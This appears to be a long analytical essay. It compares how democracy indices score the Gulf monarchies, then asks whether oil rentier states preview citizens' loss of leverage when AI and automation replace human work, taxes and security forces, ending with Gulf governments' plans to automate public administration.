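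The *Democracy Index 2025* (EIU, 2026), from The Economist Group's research arm, covers elections, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. Gulf House (2025), a research group, publishes an index of political participation that covers only the six Gulf monarchies.

| State | V-Dem electoral democracy, 2025 (0 to 1) | V-Dem liberal component, 2025 (0 to 1) | EIU, 2025 (0 to 10) | Gulf House, 2024 (0 to 1,000) |
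|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 0.17 ± 0.017 | 0.44 ± 0.068 | 3.05 | 449 |
| Kuwait | 0.14 ± 0.012 | 0.43 ± 0.054 | 2.78 | 501 |
| Bahrain | 0.14 ± 0.017 | 0.19 ± 0.047 | 2.45 | 434 |
| UAE | 0.10 ± 0.017 | 0.26 ± 0.058 | 3.18 | 330 |
| Qatar | 0.03 ± 0.005 | 0.35 ± 0.065 | 3.17 | 480 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.02 ± 0.006 | 0.18 ± 0.051 | 2.08 | 255 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, V-Dem's measure of uncertainty. The true value probably lies within about two standard deviations of the score.

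Oman ranks first on both V-Dem measures, the UAE on the EIU's, and Kuwait on Gulf House's. Saudi Arabia is last and Oman is above Bahrain in all four columns, but the rankings otherwise mostly differ.

Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100, also puts Kuwait well ahead of Saudi Arabia. Kuwait scored 31 in the organisation's *Freedom in the World 2025* and 30 in the next edition. Saudi Arabia has 9, according to *Freedom House*, a summary by the Saudi rights group Sanad.

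### How the scores are made

According to V-Dem, five or more experts typically rate each indicator, and the score describes the situation on 31 December. A statistical model combines the ratings and estimates how uncertain the result is. V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year, including past years, so scores from old and new reports may not be comparable.

EIU scores each of 60 questions 0, 0.5 or 1. Most answers come from experts and some from opinion surveys. EIU converts the points in each of the five categories to a score out of 10, then averages the five scores. The elections category has 12 questions, so one more full point there normally adds 0.83 to the category score and 0.17 to the overall score.

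Freedom House asks 25 questions worth up to four points each. Outside analysts propose the scores, expert advisers review them, and both groups agree on the final scores with Freedom House's staff, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026*. Unlike V-Dem, neither Freedom House nor EIU publishes a margin of error.

Other indices combine existing ratings, as the World Bank does for its governance indicators, which include Voice and Accountability and Government Effectiveness. Averaging many sources cancels out some of their separate errors, but not an error they all share. Two such indices may agree simply because they use the same ratings.

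International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2025* (2025) gives Oman 0.370 out of 1 for representation and ranks it 119th. Unusually, it also reports the uncertainty in that rank, which could be anywhere from 111th to 126th.

### Why states bunch at the bottom

These scales have to cover every political system from Denmark to North Korea, so many of their questions are about things that no Gulf state has. Freedom House asks whether free and fair elections produced the head of government. A hereditary ruler scores zero on this question whether he consults nobody or has to bargain with a strong parliament. In EIU's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025), Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE all score 0.00 for elections and pluralism, and Oman scores 0.08. Statisticians call this a floor effect, meaning that different states get nearly the same score because the scale goes no lower.

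The indices can also miss decline in countries that already score near the bottom. Kuwait lost seven points on Freedom House's scale after the emir closed parliament. Saudi Arabia has only one point out of 40 for political rights, so it could lose only that point there, whatever the king did. Similarly, V-Dem lists a country as "autocratizing" once its electoral score has fallen by 0.1, and treats changes of less than 0.05 as noise, but the scores of Saudi Arabia and Qatar are already too close to zero to fall by even 0.05.

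V-Dem's standard deviations make it possible to check which differences between Gulf states are clear. If the errors in two scores are independent, the test is

z = (score A − score B) / √(SD A² + SD B²)

Researchers usually want z to be about 2 or more. For Oman and Kuwait it is 0.03 / √(0.017² + 0.012²), or about 1.4, so Oman's lead could easily be due to error. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six states, nine pass this test. In eight of the nine, the lower-scoring state is Saudi Arabia or Qatar, and the ninth is Oman's lead over the UAE. V-Dem's electoral index can therefore separate the bottom two states from the rest, but it can't rank Oman, Kuwait and Bahrain.

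A statistically clear difference between two countries' scores may not reflect much difference in their citizens' influence. The standard deviation measures how precisely experts can place a country on the scale, but it doesn't show whether the scale measures the right thing. North Korea scores 0.08 for electoral democracy, four times as much as Saudi Arabia, and the gap easily passes the test. North Korea probably scores higher because it holds national elections in which all adults vote, though for candidates the ruling party has chosen, while Saudi Arabia holds none. On the liberal component, Saudi Arabia scores higher, with 0.18 against North Korea's 0.03.

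Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, Coppedge, Gerring, Knutsen and Teorell, make a related criticism in a commentary printed with the 2026 report. They argue that the main text pays too little attention to uncertainty and that the cut-offs between types of regime are arbitrary. They recommend looking at the components of democracy separately.

Their advice helps in the Gulf, where Kuwait and Bahrain have the same electoral score but Kuwait's liberal component is more than twice as high, a clear difference (z = 3.4). This difference fits the two countries' known treatment of opponents since 2011, though Kuwait's high liberal score is harder to reconcile with the closure of its parliament.

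### Did the scores move when politics changed?

EIU has published scores for the Gulf since 2006, which makes it possible to test them against known events.

| Event | EIU score before | EIU score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain: uprising and crackdown, 2011 | 3.49 (2010) | 2.92 (2011), 2.53 (2012) | −0.96 in two years |
| Oman: elected chamber gains powers, 2011 | 2.86 (2010) | 3.26 (2011) | +0.40 |
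| Oman: the same chamber loses powers, January 2021 | 3.00 (2020) | 3.00 (2021) | None |
| Qatar: council election, October 2021 | 3.24 (2020) | 3.65 (2021) | +0.41 |
| Qatar: end of council elections, November 2024 | 3.65 (2023) | 3.17 (2024) | −0.48 |
| Kuwait: suspension of parliament, May 2024 | 3.50 (2023) | 2.78 (2024) | −0.72 |

In five of the six cases, the score moved in the expected direction in the year of the event. The exception is Oman, whose score did not change in 2021 and rose to 3.12 in 2022. Oman's elected chamber was weak both before and after its powers were cut, and a checklist can easily miss such a change. The separate category scores may be more informative, since the EIU lists Oman among the ten countries whose participation scores fell furthest between 2011 and 2025.

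The scores gave little warning of upheaval. Bahrain's rose slightly between 2008 and 2010, just before the uprising. Kuwait's fell from 3.91 in 2021 to 3.50 in 2023, before the emir closed parliament. That fall could be an early sign of trouble, but it may only reflect the deadlock caused by constant conflict between deputies and ministers. If so, Kuwait lost points partly because its parliament was strong enough to obstruct the government.

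Annual scores also miss brief openings. A score for the end of 2011 reflects the repression in Bahrain, but not how close the opposition came to a deal with the crown prince that March.

The size of the changes is harder to defend than their direction. Qatar's EIU score fell two-thirds as much as Kuwait's in 2024, but Qatar's elected council had little control over policy, whereas Kuwait's assembly had forced ministers to resign. International IDEA describes the powers that Kuwait's emir suspended as unique in the Gulf. EIU's questions seem to give more weight to whether elections take place than to what the winners can do.

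### Kuwait in 2024 on four scales

The suspension of Kuwait's parliament is the best case for comparing indices, because the event was large and its date is certain.

- **EIU:** Kuwait fell from 3.50 to 2.78, losing 21 per cent of its score.
- **Freedom House:** Kuwait fell from 38 to 31, or 18 per cent, and moved from "Partly Free" to "Not Free".
- **Gulf House:** Kuwait lost 33 points and ended on 501, a fall of 6 per cent.
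- **V-Dem:** Kuwait was one of ten countries newly listed as autocratizing in 2025, according to Democracy Without Borders. To qualify, its electoral score must have fallen by at least 0.1. As it is now 0.14, it must once have been at least 0.24, so the fall was at least 42 per cent. Some of it may have come before 2024.

V-Dem published that list in March 2026, almost two years after the suspension. A country joins the list only when its total fall passes the threshold, so the delay doesn't mean that V-Dem's experts were slow to notice.

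Gulf House ranked Kuwait first in the Gulf for political participation in the year Kuwait lost its parliament. Qatar gained eight points in the same edition, perhaps because the researchers finished before the November referendum that ended council elections. Gulf House scores states on ten subjects, including gender, transparency and civil society, so a state can lose its legislature and keep most of its score.

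### Why the UAE outscores Kuwait

EIU's categories show how a state with a weak council can overtake one with a more open political life. These are the scores for 2024:

| Category | Kuwait | UAE | UAE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and pluralism | 0.92 | 0.00 | −0.92 |
| Functioning of government | 3.21 | 4.29 | +1.08 |
| Political participation | 2.78 | 2.78 | 0.00 |
| Political culture | 3.75 | 5.63 | +1.88 |
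| Civil liberties | 3.24 | 2.65 | −0.59 |
| Average | 2.78 | 3.07 | +0.29 |

Kuwait scored higher than the UAE on elections and civil liberties, even in the year its parliament closed. The UAE scored higher overall because of its marks for political culture and the functioning of government. Without those two categories, Kuwait would average 2.31 and the UAE 1.81, and Kuwait would lead all six Gulf states.

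The political culture score warrants particular caution because it depends partly on what people tell pollsters about democracy and their leaders, and Gulf citizens may be afraid to answer honestly. Where EIU has no survey for a country, it uses results from similar countries and expert judgement.

EIU could say that it never set out to measure citizens' leverage over their government. Our World in Data's *Democracy Index* (2025) describes the index as covering, among other things, whether people have a functioning government "that acts on their behalf", and recommends it to readers who want a broad view of democracy. That is reasonable to measure, but a government can act on people's behalf out of generosity, so an average that includes this can't show whether citizens could make it act. The same problem explains how Qatar could score higher than Kuwait in 2023 (3.65 against 3.50).

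### What the indices leave out

None of these indices records how often a request at a majlis or diwaniya succeeds. V-Dem's "deliberative component" comes closest. It rates how far leaders give reasons for their decisions, respect counterarguments and consult people. Kuwait scores 0.60 and Qatar 0.47, both far higher than their scores for electoral democracy. But the standard deviations are 0.142 and 0.134, so the scores don't reliably distinguish the two countries. A rating of consultation also doesn't show whether a ruler could have refused.

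The loss of nationality barely shows in the indices. Freedom House took one point off Kuwait's score for freedom of movement because many people who lost their citizenship can no longer travel freely. EIU's score for Kuwait stayed at 2.78 in 2025, although the government kept withdrawing citizenship all year.

Withdrawing nationality can raise a country's suffrage score, because V-Dem measures suffrage as the share of adult citizens who have the right to vote. Suppose 900,000 of a country's million adult citizens may vote. If the state withdraws nationality from 50,000 of the other 100,000, the share rises from 90 to about 95 per cent, though nobody has gained a vote. In Bahrain, the authorities have granted citizenship to try to weaken the opposition. ACHRS, a Jordanian human rights group, reports that International IDEA's data show inclusive suffrage there but low marks for credible elections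 and an effective parliament.

The same definition leaves out migrants. If every adult Qatari could vote for a powerful parliament, about 88 per cent of the country's residents would still be unable to vote because they are not citizens. Most democracies also reserve national elections for citizens, but their citizens are rarely such a small minority.

Freedom House considers how states treat foreigners as part of civil liberties. Its latest report on Kuwait describes hundreds of deportations under a new immigration law and a July 2025 rule requiring migrant workers to get their employer's permission to travel abroad. Gulf House has a separate scale for foreign communities.

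Finally, none of the indices measures how the government is funded. According to Sanad, Freedom House's text on Saudi Arabia mentions oil-funded public spending as a means of political control. But none of Freedom House's 25 questions covers dependence on oil money. Two states with the same institutions would therefore get the same scores even if one were funded by its citizens' taxes and the other by gas exports. This omission is sensible if the aim is to measure democracy, because it lets researchers test whether oil income affects democracy. It is a problem only for readers who take the score as a measure of citizens' bargaining power.

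### What would a better indicator look like?

A useful indicator of Gulf citizens' influence would have to meet four criteria:

1. **It varies between these states.** A question that gives all six the same answer is no help in comparing them.
2. **It moves before real change, or along with it.** EIU's score usually does the second, but it missed Oman's new law in 2021.
3. **It is hard to fake.** The UAE enlarged its electoral college about sixtyfold without giving the council much more power, so the number of voters is a poor guide.
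4. **It separates leverage from generosity.** It should depend on what a government does when it and its citizens want different things. A new clinic that the ruler wanted to build anyway should not count.

None of the indices meets all four criteria. The World Bank's indicators help with the fourth because they keep voice separate from government effectiveness, whereas the EIU's index averages the two. The Open Budget Survey, which covers what budget information governments publish, does better on the third because anyone can check whether a document has been published. But a government can publish its budget even if only the ruler has the power to change it.

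Researchers could instead count disputes. Each year they would list the decisions that citizens or their representatives openly opposed, and record how often the government gave way, how much giving way cost and what happened to the people who objected. In Oman between 2011 and 2015, the elected chamber passed at least eight draft laws of its own. The government acted on none of them but backed down over consumer protection, which would count as one success in at least nine disputes. The Saudi record would include the pay cuts that the king reversed and the VAT that he kept.

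Such a count would be harder to fake than turnout, though a government could announce a cut it never intended to make and then withdraw it. Researchers would also have to publish the number of disputes next to the success rate, because if fear stops people from objecting to anything important, a government can look highly responsive by giving way on a few small matters.

The count would therefore be more useful alongside a measure of what citizens could withhold, such as the share of government revenue they provide, which is probably about a fifth in Saudi Arabia. That share might rise years before citizens used the leverage it gave them to win anything. A change in the success rate would then show whether they had turned that leverage into influence.

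## How far do oil monarchies preview government when AI does the work?

The Gulf monarchies show that a government can keep its citizens comfortable for decades while needing little of their work or tax, and that these citizens have trouble influencing it. They are a weaker guide to how much wealth people would have in an AI economy, or to what would happen if machines replaced police as well as workers. Several writers on AI have made the comparison since 2025, and most warn that the outcome could be worse than in the Gulf.

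### The argument from rentier states

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence governments in two ways. They vote, petition and protest. They also have influence because governments depend on them for taxes, labour, soldiers and everyday cooperation, which gives rulers a reason to look after even people who ask for nothing. If AI did most of the work and AI profits supplied most of the tax, this second kind of influence would fade. Voting might then matter less too, because a government would lose little by ignoring voters or restricting their rights. The paper cites rentier states as places where some of this has already happened.

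The scenario could come about without a sudden takeover by machines, because ministries would automate to save money and countries would automate their armies to keep up with rivals.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine developed the comparison with oil states at length in "The Intelligence Curse", an April 2025 essay summarised in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). They took the name from the "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties. They think powerful people invest in everyone else because it brings them taxes or profits, or because it helps them stay in power. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies gets no financial return from a good school, so it has less reason to pay for one.

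Drago and Laine discuss two countries that escaped the worst of the curse, Norway and Oman. They credit Norway's escape to good government, which it already had when it found oil, and doubt that many countries could copy it. They accept that Oman built its welfare state in response to a revolt, but argue that this would not help people in an AI economy because the ruler's incentives stay the same, he can go back to repression later, and AI surveillance and drones could make revolt hopeless.

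Their second reason fits Oman poorly, because the state kept up its services for decades after defeating the rebels. Their third reason is much stronger. If fear of revolt made oil-rich rulers generous, a ruler with no revolt to fear might be less generous.

### Poverty or powerlessness?

Some versions of the argument misdescribe the Gulf. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". Poverty is widespread in Venezuela, but Saudis and Omanis have free schools and hospitals, and few Omani children now die young.

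Drago and Laine contrast Oman's record with Equatorial Guinea's, but they too expect neglect to be the usual result. They also put oil at 75 per cent of Saudi state revenue, which is now too high, since taxes supply about a third.

People could lose political power without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may live well but can no longer steer the economy or the state. In the relative case, crime and petty corruption might fall and public services might improve. People might still vote, but officials would rely on AI systems to draft and carry out policy, and protest would achieve little.

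Evidence from the Gulf supports this version. Qataris have excellent benefits, but their council is appointed. Pointing to Gulf hospitals answers Irwin and colleagues, but it doesn't show that Qataris could stop their government from closing a hospital.

### How much money would it take?

The comparison with well-supported Gulf citizens also assumes that an AI-funded government would have enough money to be generous. Oil revenue per citizen varies enormously among oil states.

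Qatar's oil and gas revenue fell by 75.2 per cent in a year to 10.7 billion riyals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Haberler's *Katar bütçesi Hürmüz kriziyle ilk 9 ayda 54,3 milyar riyal açık verdi* (2026). It must have been about 43 billion riyals a year earlier, or about 47 billion dollars at an annual rate. Saudi Arabia expects total revenue of 1,191 billion riyals in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). Taxes provide 397 billion of this, according to 刘's *沙特2027年预算出炉* (2026), which leaves at most 794 billion riyals, or 212 billion dollars, from oil. Nigeria, with about 230 million people, pumps roughly 1.5 million barrels a day. The table values this oil at 80 dollars a barrel and counts the whole price as government revenue, which greatly overstates what the government receives.

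The last column shows how much the United States government would need to take in each year to have the same amount per citizen, based on about 320 million citizens.

| State | Oil and gas revenue a year | Revenue per citizen | Equivalent for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar, before the 2026 war | $47 billion | $125,000 | $40 trillion |
| Qatar, at the rate of July to September 2026 | $12 billion | $31,000 | $10 trillion |
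| Saudi Arabia, 2026 | Up to $212 billion | Up to $10,800 | Up to $3.5 trillion |
| Nigeria | Up to $44 billion | Up to $190 | Up to $61 billion |

Even after losing three-quarters of its oil and gas revenue, Qatar was receiving almost three times as much per citizen as Saudi Arabia. To match Qatar's pre-war revenue per citizen, the United States would need more than its current GDP of about 31 trillion dollars. If the US economy grew fivefold, the same sum would be about a quarter of GDP, roughly the share that federal, state and local governments collect in tax today.

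The Saudi level is within reach, but it would not make Americans feel like Gulf citizens. It roughly equals what the federal government already spends on Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid, its main pension and health care programmes. Taxes on people's incomes and wages fund most of that spending, so if AI wiped out those taxes, a Saudi-sized rent would do little more than keep the programmes going.

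The taxes that American politicians and executives have proposed so far are much too small for this. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists several of them, including a 3 per cent levy on revenue from the use of AI models, which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested, and a 10 per cent surcharge from Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo. The sales needed to fund a given payment are

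sales = (number of citizens × payment per citizen) / tax rate

To provide 10,800 dollars per citizen, the 3 per cent levy would need AI sales of 115 trillion dollars a year, nearly four times American GDP. The 10 per cent surcharge would need 35 trillion. Neither proposal was meant to replace the income tax. But a government that wanted to treat a large population as Qatar treats its citizens would have to tax AI profits heavily or own a large part of the companies.

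Many countries would have no AI companies to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* models this through the share of AI intellectual property that foreigners own. When that share is high, profits leave the country while its workers lose the wages it used to tax. Such a country would be more like an oil importer than Qatar. Irwin and colleagues would tax AI where people use it, partly so these countries also get some revenue.

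### Who would collect the rent?

Rent, as defined in Daoud's Belfer Center essay, takes little human work to produce, comes from abroad, and is paid to the government. Gulf governments receive their rent directly. AI revenue in a largely automated economy would meet the first condition but fits the other two less well.

Private companies would receive the money from AI first, at least in the United States, and the government would have to tax them to get a share. The companies could bargain over the terms, as Kuwait's merchants once did. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) expects governments that lose income tax to strike a deal with the AI industry, giving it a say in what the state pays for. The government would still depend on domestic companies, though not on most of its citizens. A token tax of the kind Irwin and colleagues propose would raise money without changing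 this.

An AI company may also sell much of its product to customers at home, whereas the Gulf sells most of its oil abroad. But ordinary people would probably have little leverage as consumers if they lived on state payments, because the state or the companies would be getting their own money back, as happens when the Saudi teacher returns part of her government salary as VAT. Carvalho adds that a rich family with a robot factory could use the robots to grow its food and build its houses, so it would need no customers and make no sales for a government to tax.

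Citizens can benefit when their rulers depend on foreign support. Kuwait's rulers conceded a parliament in 1961 and restored it after 1990 partly because they needed foreign support and had to show that Kuwaitis backed them. The rulers of a country that made its own AI and automated its army would rarely need foreign support in this way.

A government funded by AI might also have safer revenue than an oil monarchy. In the third quarter of 2026, with most of its gas stuck behind the Strait of Hormuz, Qatar ran a deficit of 22.8 billion riyals (The Peninsula's *State budget posts QR22.8 billion deficit in Q3 2026* (2026)), or about 16,500 dollars for each citizen. But countries that rent AI from abroad would face a similar danger. Carvalho warns that their suppliers could halt much of a country's economy by cutting off access.

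Oil also runs out or loses its market, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Muasher argues in *The Twilight of Oil in an Age of Uncertainty* (2026) that Middle Eastern states must now build productive economies and rethink their domestic political settlements because the world's energy system is changing. Drago and Laine point out that AI will not run out, so a government living on it would face less of this pressure.

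But AI could become cheap. Rents last only while a resource is scarce, and if many firms offered equally good models, competition would push prices down towards cost. Carvalho thought this more likely after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download. Cheap AI would spread power more widely and let customers keep more of the gains, but governments would have smaller AI profits to tax, and the jobs lost to AI would not come back.

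### Machines that cannot strike or refuse orders

Foreigners do much of the Gulf's work, and they can strike, slow down or go home. If AI systems do what their owners want, replacing migrants with machines would remove one of the few groups whose refusal to work could hurt a Gulf economy. It would make less difference to citizens' leverage, because they have already lost most of the power they could get from refusing to work.

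Replacing soldiers and police with AI would matter more to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human security forces limit a government: it cannot do too much harm to the people its forces come from, and individual officers can refuse orders. Kuwait's police chief did so in 1956. Bahrain weakened both limits by recruiting foreigners, and in 2011 almost all its forces obeyed orders. An automated force would weaken them further, because it would have no relatives among protesters and would not need to be persuaded or paid.

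Carvalho cites evidence that AI is already helping governments contain protest. Researchers found that Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. But identifying protesters is much easier than replacing an army. As long as a ruler needs human guards, they can turn on him, and they will want their families looked after.

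Most of the leverage Gulf citizens still have is their ability to refuse to obey. If AI took that ability away, the Gulf states would be too optimistic a preview of life in an AI economy.

### What Norway can and cannot show

Norway is the standard counterexample to the claim that oil money must ruin democracy. When oil companies found a large field off its coast in 1969, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption. By 2025 its sovereign wealth fund held more than 1.7 trillion dollars, or about 300,000 dollars per person. Norway's budget rule lets the government spend roughly 3 per cent of the fund a year, or about 9,000 dollars per person. That is close to what Saudi Arabia gets from oil for each citizen, but Norwegians can vote their government out.

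Drago and Laine cite research on other countries showing that most became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for the United States and other democracies that have strong institutions before any large AI revenue arrives.

Norway's citizens, however, have never lost their economic importance. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue, and most of the rest comes from workers and their employers. Norway has also protected the link between work and welfare. Its social assistance goes to people who are willing to work but cannot find a job, or who are poor for reasons beyond their control, according to The National's *Myths and truths of the resource curse*. Norway's old institutions and its citizens' economic leverage have supported each other, so its experience does not show whether the institutions would survive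 without that leverage.

Kuwait comes closer to a test, since its parliament lasted for decades, with interruptions, while its citizens paid almost no tax. But the parliament was founded after the oil money began to arrive, and the emir closed it without much difficulty.

### Migrants as another preview

Many people in an AI economy might end up like the Gulf's migrants, who do essential work but have no say in government. Writers on AI usually compare future citizens to Qatari or Saudi citizens instead.

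Foreigners hold almost all of Qatar's private-sector jobs. The country needs them, but they have little power because an employer can replace almost any one of them, and a worker who organises a strike may have to leave the country. The pearl merchants who left Kuwait in 1909 had much more power because the ruler could not replace them.

This is a problem for the simplest version of the AI argument, that governments look after people because they need their work. Work gives people leverage only if they can withhold it together and survive doing so. In Europe and North America, unions, votes and a secure right to stay in the country helped workers turn their importance into political power.

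The Gulf example also suggests that people could lose leverage long before AI does all the work. Suppose a company needs 1,000 accountants and AI then does 90 per cent of their work. The company still needs 100, but there are now ten qualified people for every job, so it can easily replace any one of them. Unlike most Gulf migrants, these accountants would be citizens with votes, which might become their main protection.

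Supporters of a workless future sometimes invoke ancient Athens. Carvalho describes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's idea of a "Digital Athens", in which machines do the work that slaves did in Athens and people are free for art and politics. The Gulf already has a class of citizens who have leisure and live partly on other people's work, but their rulers have kept most of the political power. Carvalho similarly objects that Digital Athens assumes democracy would survive the change in who owns and produces everything.

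### Is this too pessimistic?

One reply is that AI will not replace most workers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* counts this among the optimists' views, and contrasts it with the opinion of Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman that demand for human labour will disappear. In 2023 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson expected AI to lower many people's wages without creating "a completely workless future". If they are right, governments will still need to tax workers, though perhaps fewer of them. Less than two years later, Carvalho thought AI might already be moving faster than they had expected.

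Trammell and Ho (2026) challenge the pessimistic view more directly in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI and robots that can do essentially any human job. They suggest that this view "may be too fatalistic", because every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labour has little market value, including the disabled and above all the elderly. Taxpayers sustain these payments by supporting a legal system that punishes anyone who refuses to pay. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would prevent such an arrangement from lasting.

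Pensioners show that people can receive generous support without working, but their example is less reassuring about whether people would keep political power if AI did the work. Pensioners vote in large numbers, many of them paid taxes for 40 years, and younger voters expect to grow old themselves. The owners of AI companies would have no similar reason to expect to live on a basic income one day. Gulf citizens are stronger evidence against predictions of neglect, because they have received generous benefits even though most lack a meaningful vote. But young Saudis and Omanis could not stop their governments from withdrawing the job guarantee.

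Trammell and Ho themselves understand why people might want a firmer guarantee than the goodwill of the rich.

### Who should own the machines?

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control they would give people over capital, meaning the machines, buildings and companies that produce the income. The table below runs from least control to most, and its last column adds the closest existing cases.

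| Proposal | What people would have | Closest existing case |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from wealthy owners | Private charity |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the state | Saudi Arabia's Citizen's Account, though it favours poorer citizens |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Benefits from companies that the state owns | Alaska's fund pays cash dividends; Norway's helps pay for public services |
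| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, perhaps with limits on selling them | Kuwait's gift to citizens of most of the shares in Warba Bank, around 2010 |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Shares, and a device that can shut down some of the machines | None |

Trammell and Ho rank sovereign wealth funds above basic income because the state can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. The Gulf gives a reason to doubt this part of their ranking. A fund gives citizens more control if they control the state, but citizens of Kuwait and Qatar have little say in what their countries' funds buy, and the funds have made the governments less dependent on them. A monthly payment would at least give citizens some of the money.

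Giving people their own shares would avoid this problem, but only if courts protected their ownership. When Kuwait withdraws people's nationality, they have trouble exercising their property rights. A government that gave AI shares to citizens and also decided who counted as a citizen could take people's shares back by revoking their citizenship. People would need rights to their shares that did not depend on whether the government considered them loyal.

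Kill switches would come closest to replacing the strike. If thousands of people could each turn off a few robots, a government that ignored them would lose output, just as it does when workers walk out. Trammell and Ho mention the proposal mainly to illustrate how far control could go, and recognise its dangers. A disgruntled owner might shut down part of a power station, for example, and a government with automated police could seize the devices.

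Irwin and colleagues want governments to introduce token taxes before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. Timing may matter even more for ownership, since people will find it easier to win shares in AI companies while governments and employers still need their work. Kuwait's merchants had similar bargaining power before oil and could not regain it afterwards.

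## What happens to the Gulf bargain when its own work is automated?

Automation threatens the Gulf bargain because a government job is the main way oil money reaches citizens, and much government work is clerical. By late 2026 the UAE planned to move half of its federal services and operations to AI within two years, and Saudi Arabia was paying some civil servants to resign. Neither government had announced large job losses caused by AI. If ministries come to need far fewer clerks, rulers could keep employing people who have little to do, or openly pay them without requiring any work. They could also stop hiring, which would leave more young citizens with neither a salary nor a payment from the state.

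### Why the public job matters

Citizens hold about 85 per cent of government jobs in the Gulf but only 16 per cent of private ones, according to Georgetown University's *AI and Opportunities for Local Talent in the Gulf*. These shares are plausible, but the article's total of 12 million government jobs can't be right. At 85 per cent, more than 10 million citizens would work in government, but only about 6 million work in any sector by the article's own count.

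When a Gulf ministry replaces clerks with software, it saves their wages, as a bank would, but it also stops supporting their families, which was part of the reason for employing them. The World Economic Forum's *How to create more jobs in a fast-changing Middle East* (2019) described this dilemma. Automation would make the region's governments more efficient, but they were also its largest employers.

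### What the UAE and Saudi Arabia have done

The UAE's plan relies on AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks by themselves, such as checking an application, looking up records and issuing a permit. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced the plan in April 2026. Its aims include lower operating costs, and the government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the technology (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). In May the cabinet chose the first services to convert and approved training for all 80,000 federal employees (Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*).

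| Employer | In use or launched | Target or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| UAE federal government | Four agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support; about 140 AI assistants at one ministry | Half of services and operations by 2028; tasks to take at most half as long |
| Dubai government | 93 agents for personnel, finance and procurement | Savings of 812,000 working hours and 151 million dirhams (41 million dollars) a year |
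| ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company | More than 115 agents in office functions | |
| Saudi government | Humain One, an agent product, and a chatbot for interior ministry staff | |

The federal and ADNOC figures come from Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, WAM's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) and Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap*. The Dubai figures come from Saseendran's *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services*.

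Dubai's forecast is fairly modest. If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, 812,000 hours equal about 450 jobs, or roughly five in each of the 85 government bodies involved. The federal government is much more ambitious and wants its 80,000 employees to produce as much as 800,000 could, according to WAM. At that rate, 8,000 people could do all of today's work. But in the strategy the cabinet approved in November, the government promises only to halve the time tasks take, which would leave enough work for 40,000.

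Officials say they will use the extra capacity to do more. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge, said that AI frees people rather than replacing them. The federal AI agents launched in May also seem designed to assist staff. The customer service agent, for example, finds information for the person answering the query. In these announcements, officials do not say how many posts the government will cut or protect.

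Abu Dhabi has committed $3.5 billion to becoming what it calls an AI-native government by 2027. Ashish Koshy, who runs the AI company Inception, told Fast Company Middle East that such plans directly affect routine public jobs.

In Saudi Arabia the main supplier is Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund founded in 2025. In October 2025 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said that Humain One was already in use across the government (Maccioni and Ramadan 2025, *Saudi AI firm Humain deploys Humain One product across government*). Amin was describing his own product, and it could be available in every ministry without doing much of the work there. The interior ministry introduced the chatbot for finding information and routine office tasks (Zawya). The clearest report of jobs disappearing concerns Humain itself, where more than 150 agents help run the company and have replaced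 several full-time roles in arranging business travel (Zawya).

Humain also builds data centres and wants 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, about four times what the whole kingdom had in early 2026 (Hancock, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, 2026). Work has begun on the first 100 megawatts of a campus on the Red Sea (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). Iran attacked American-operated data centres in the Gulf during the war, according to Alexander's *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (2026), but Humain says it is still on schedule.

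### Paying civil servants to leave

Saudi Arabia's "Golden Handshake" comes closest to an official programme for cutting posts. The government set aside 12.75 billion riyals (3.4 billion dollars) over three years to pay civil servants who agree to resign. It wants to spend less on wages, move citizens into private firms and make room for people with digital skills (Semafor). Employees with lower qualifications have priority, and the scheme will gradually extend to others (Saudipedia's *List of Rules and Conditions of the Golden Handshake Program* (2026)). Public-school teachers can also apply (Okaz).

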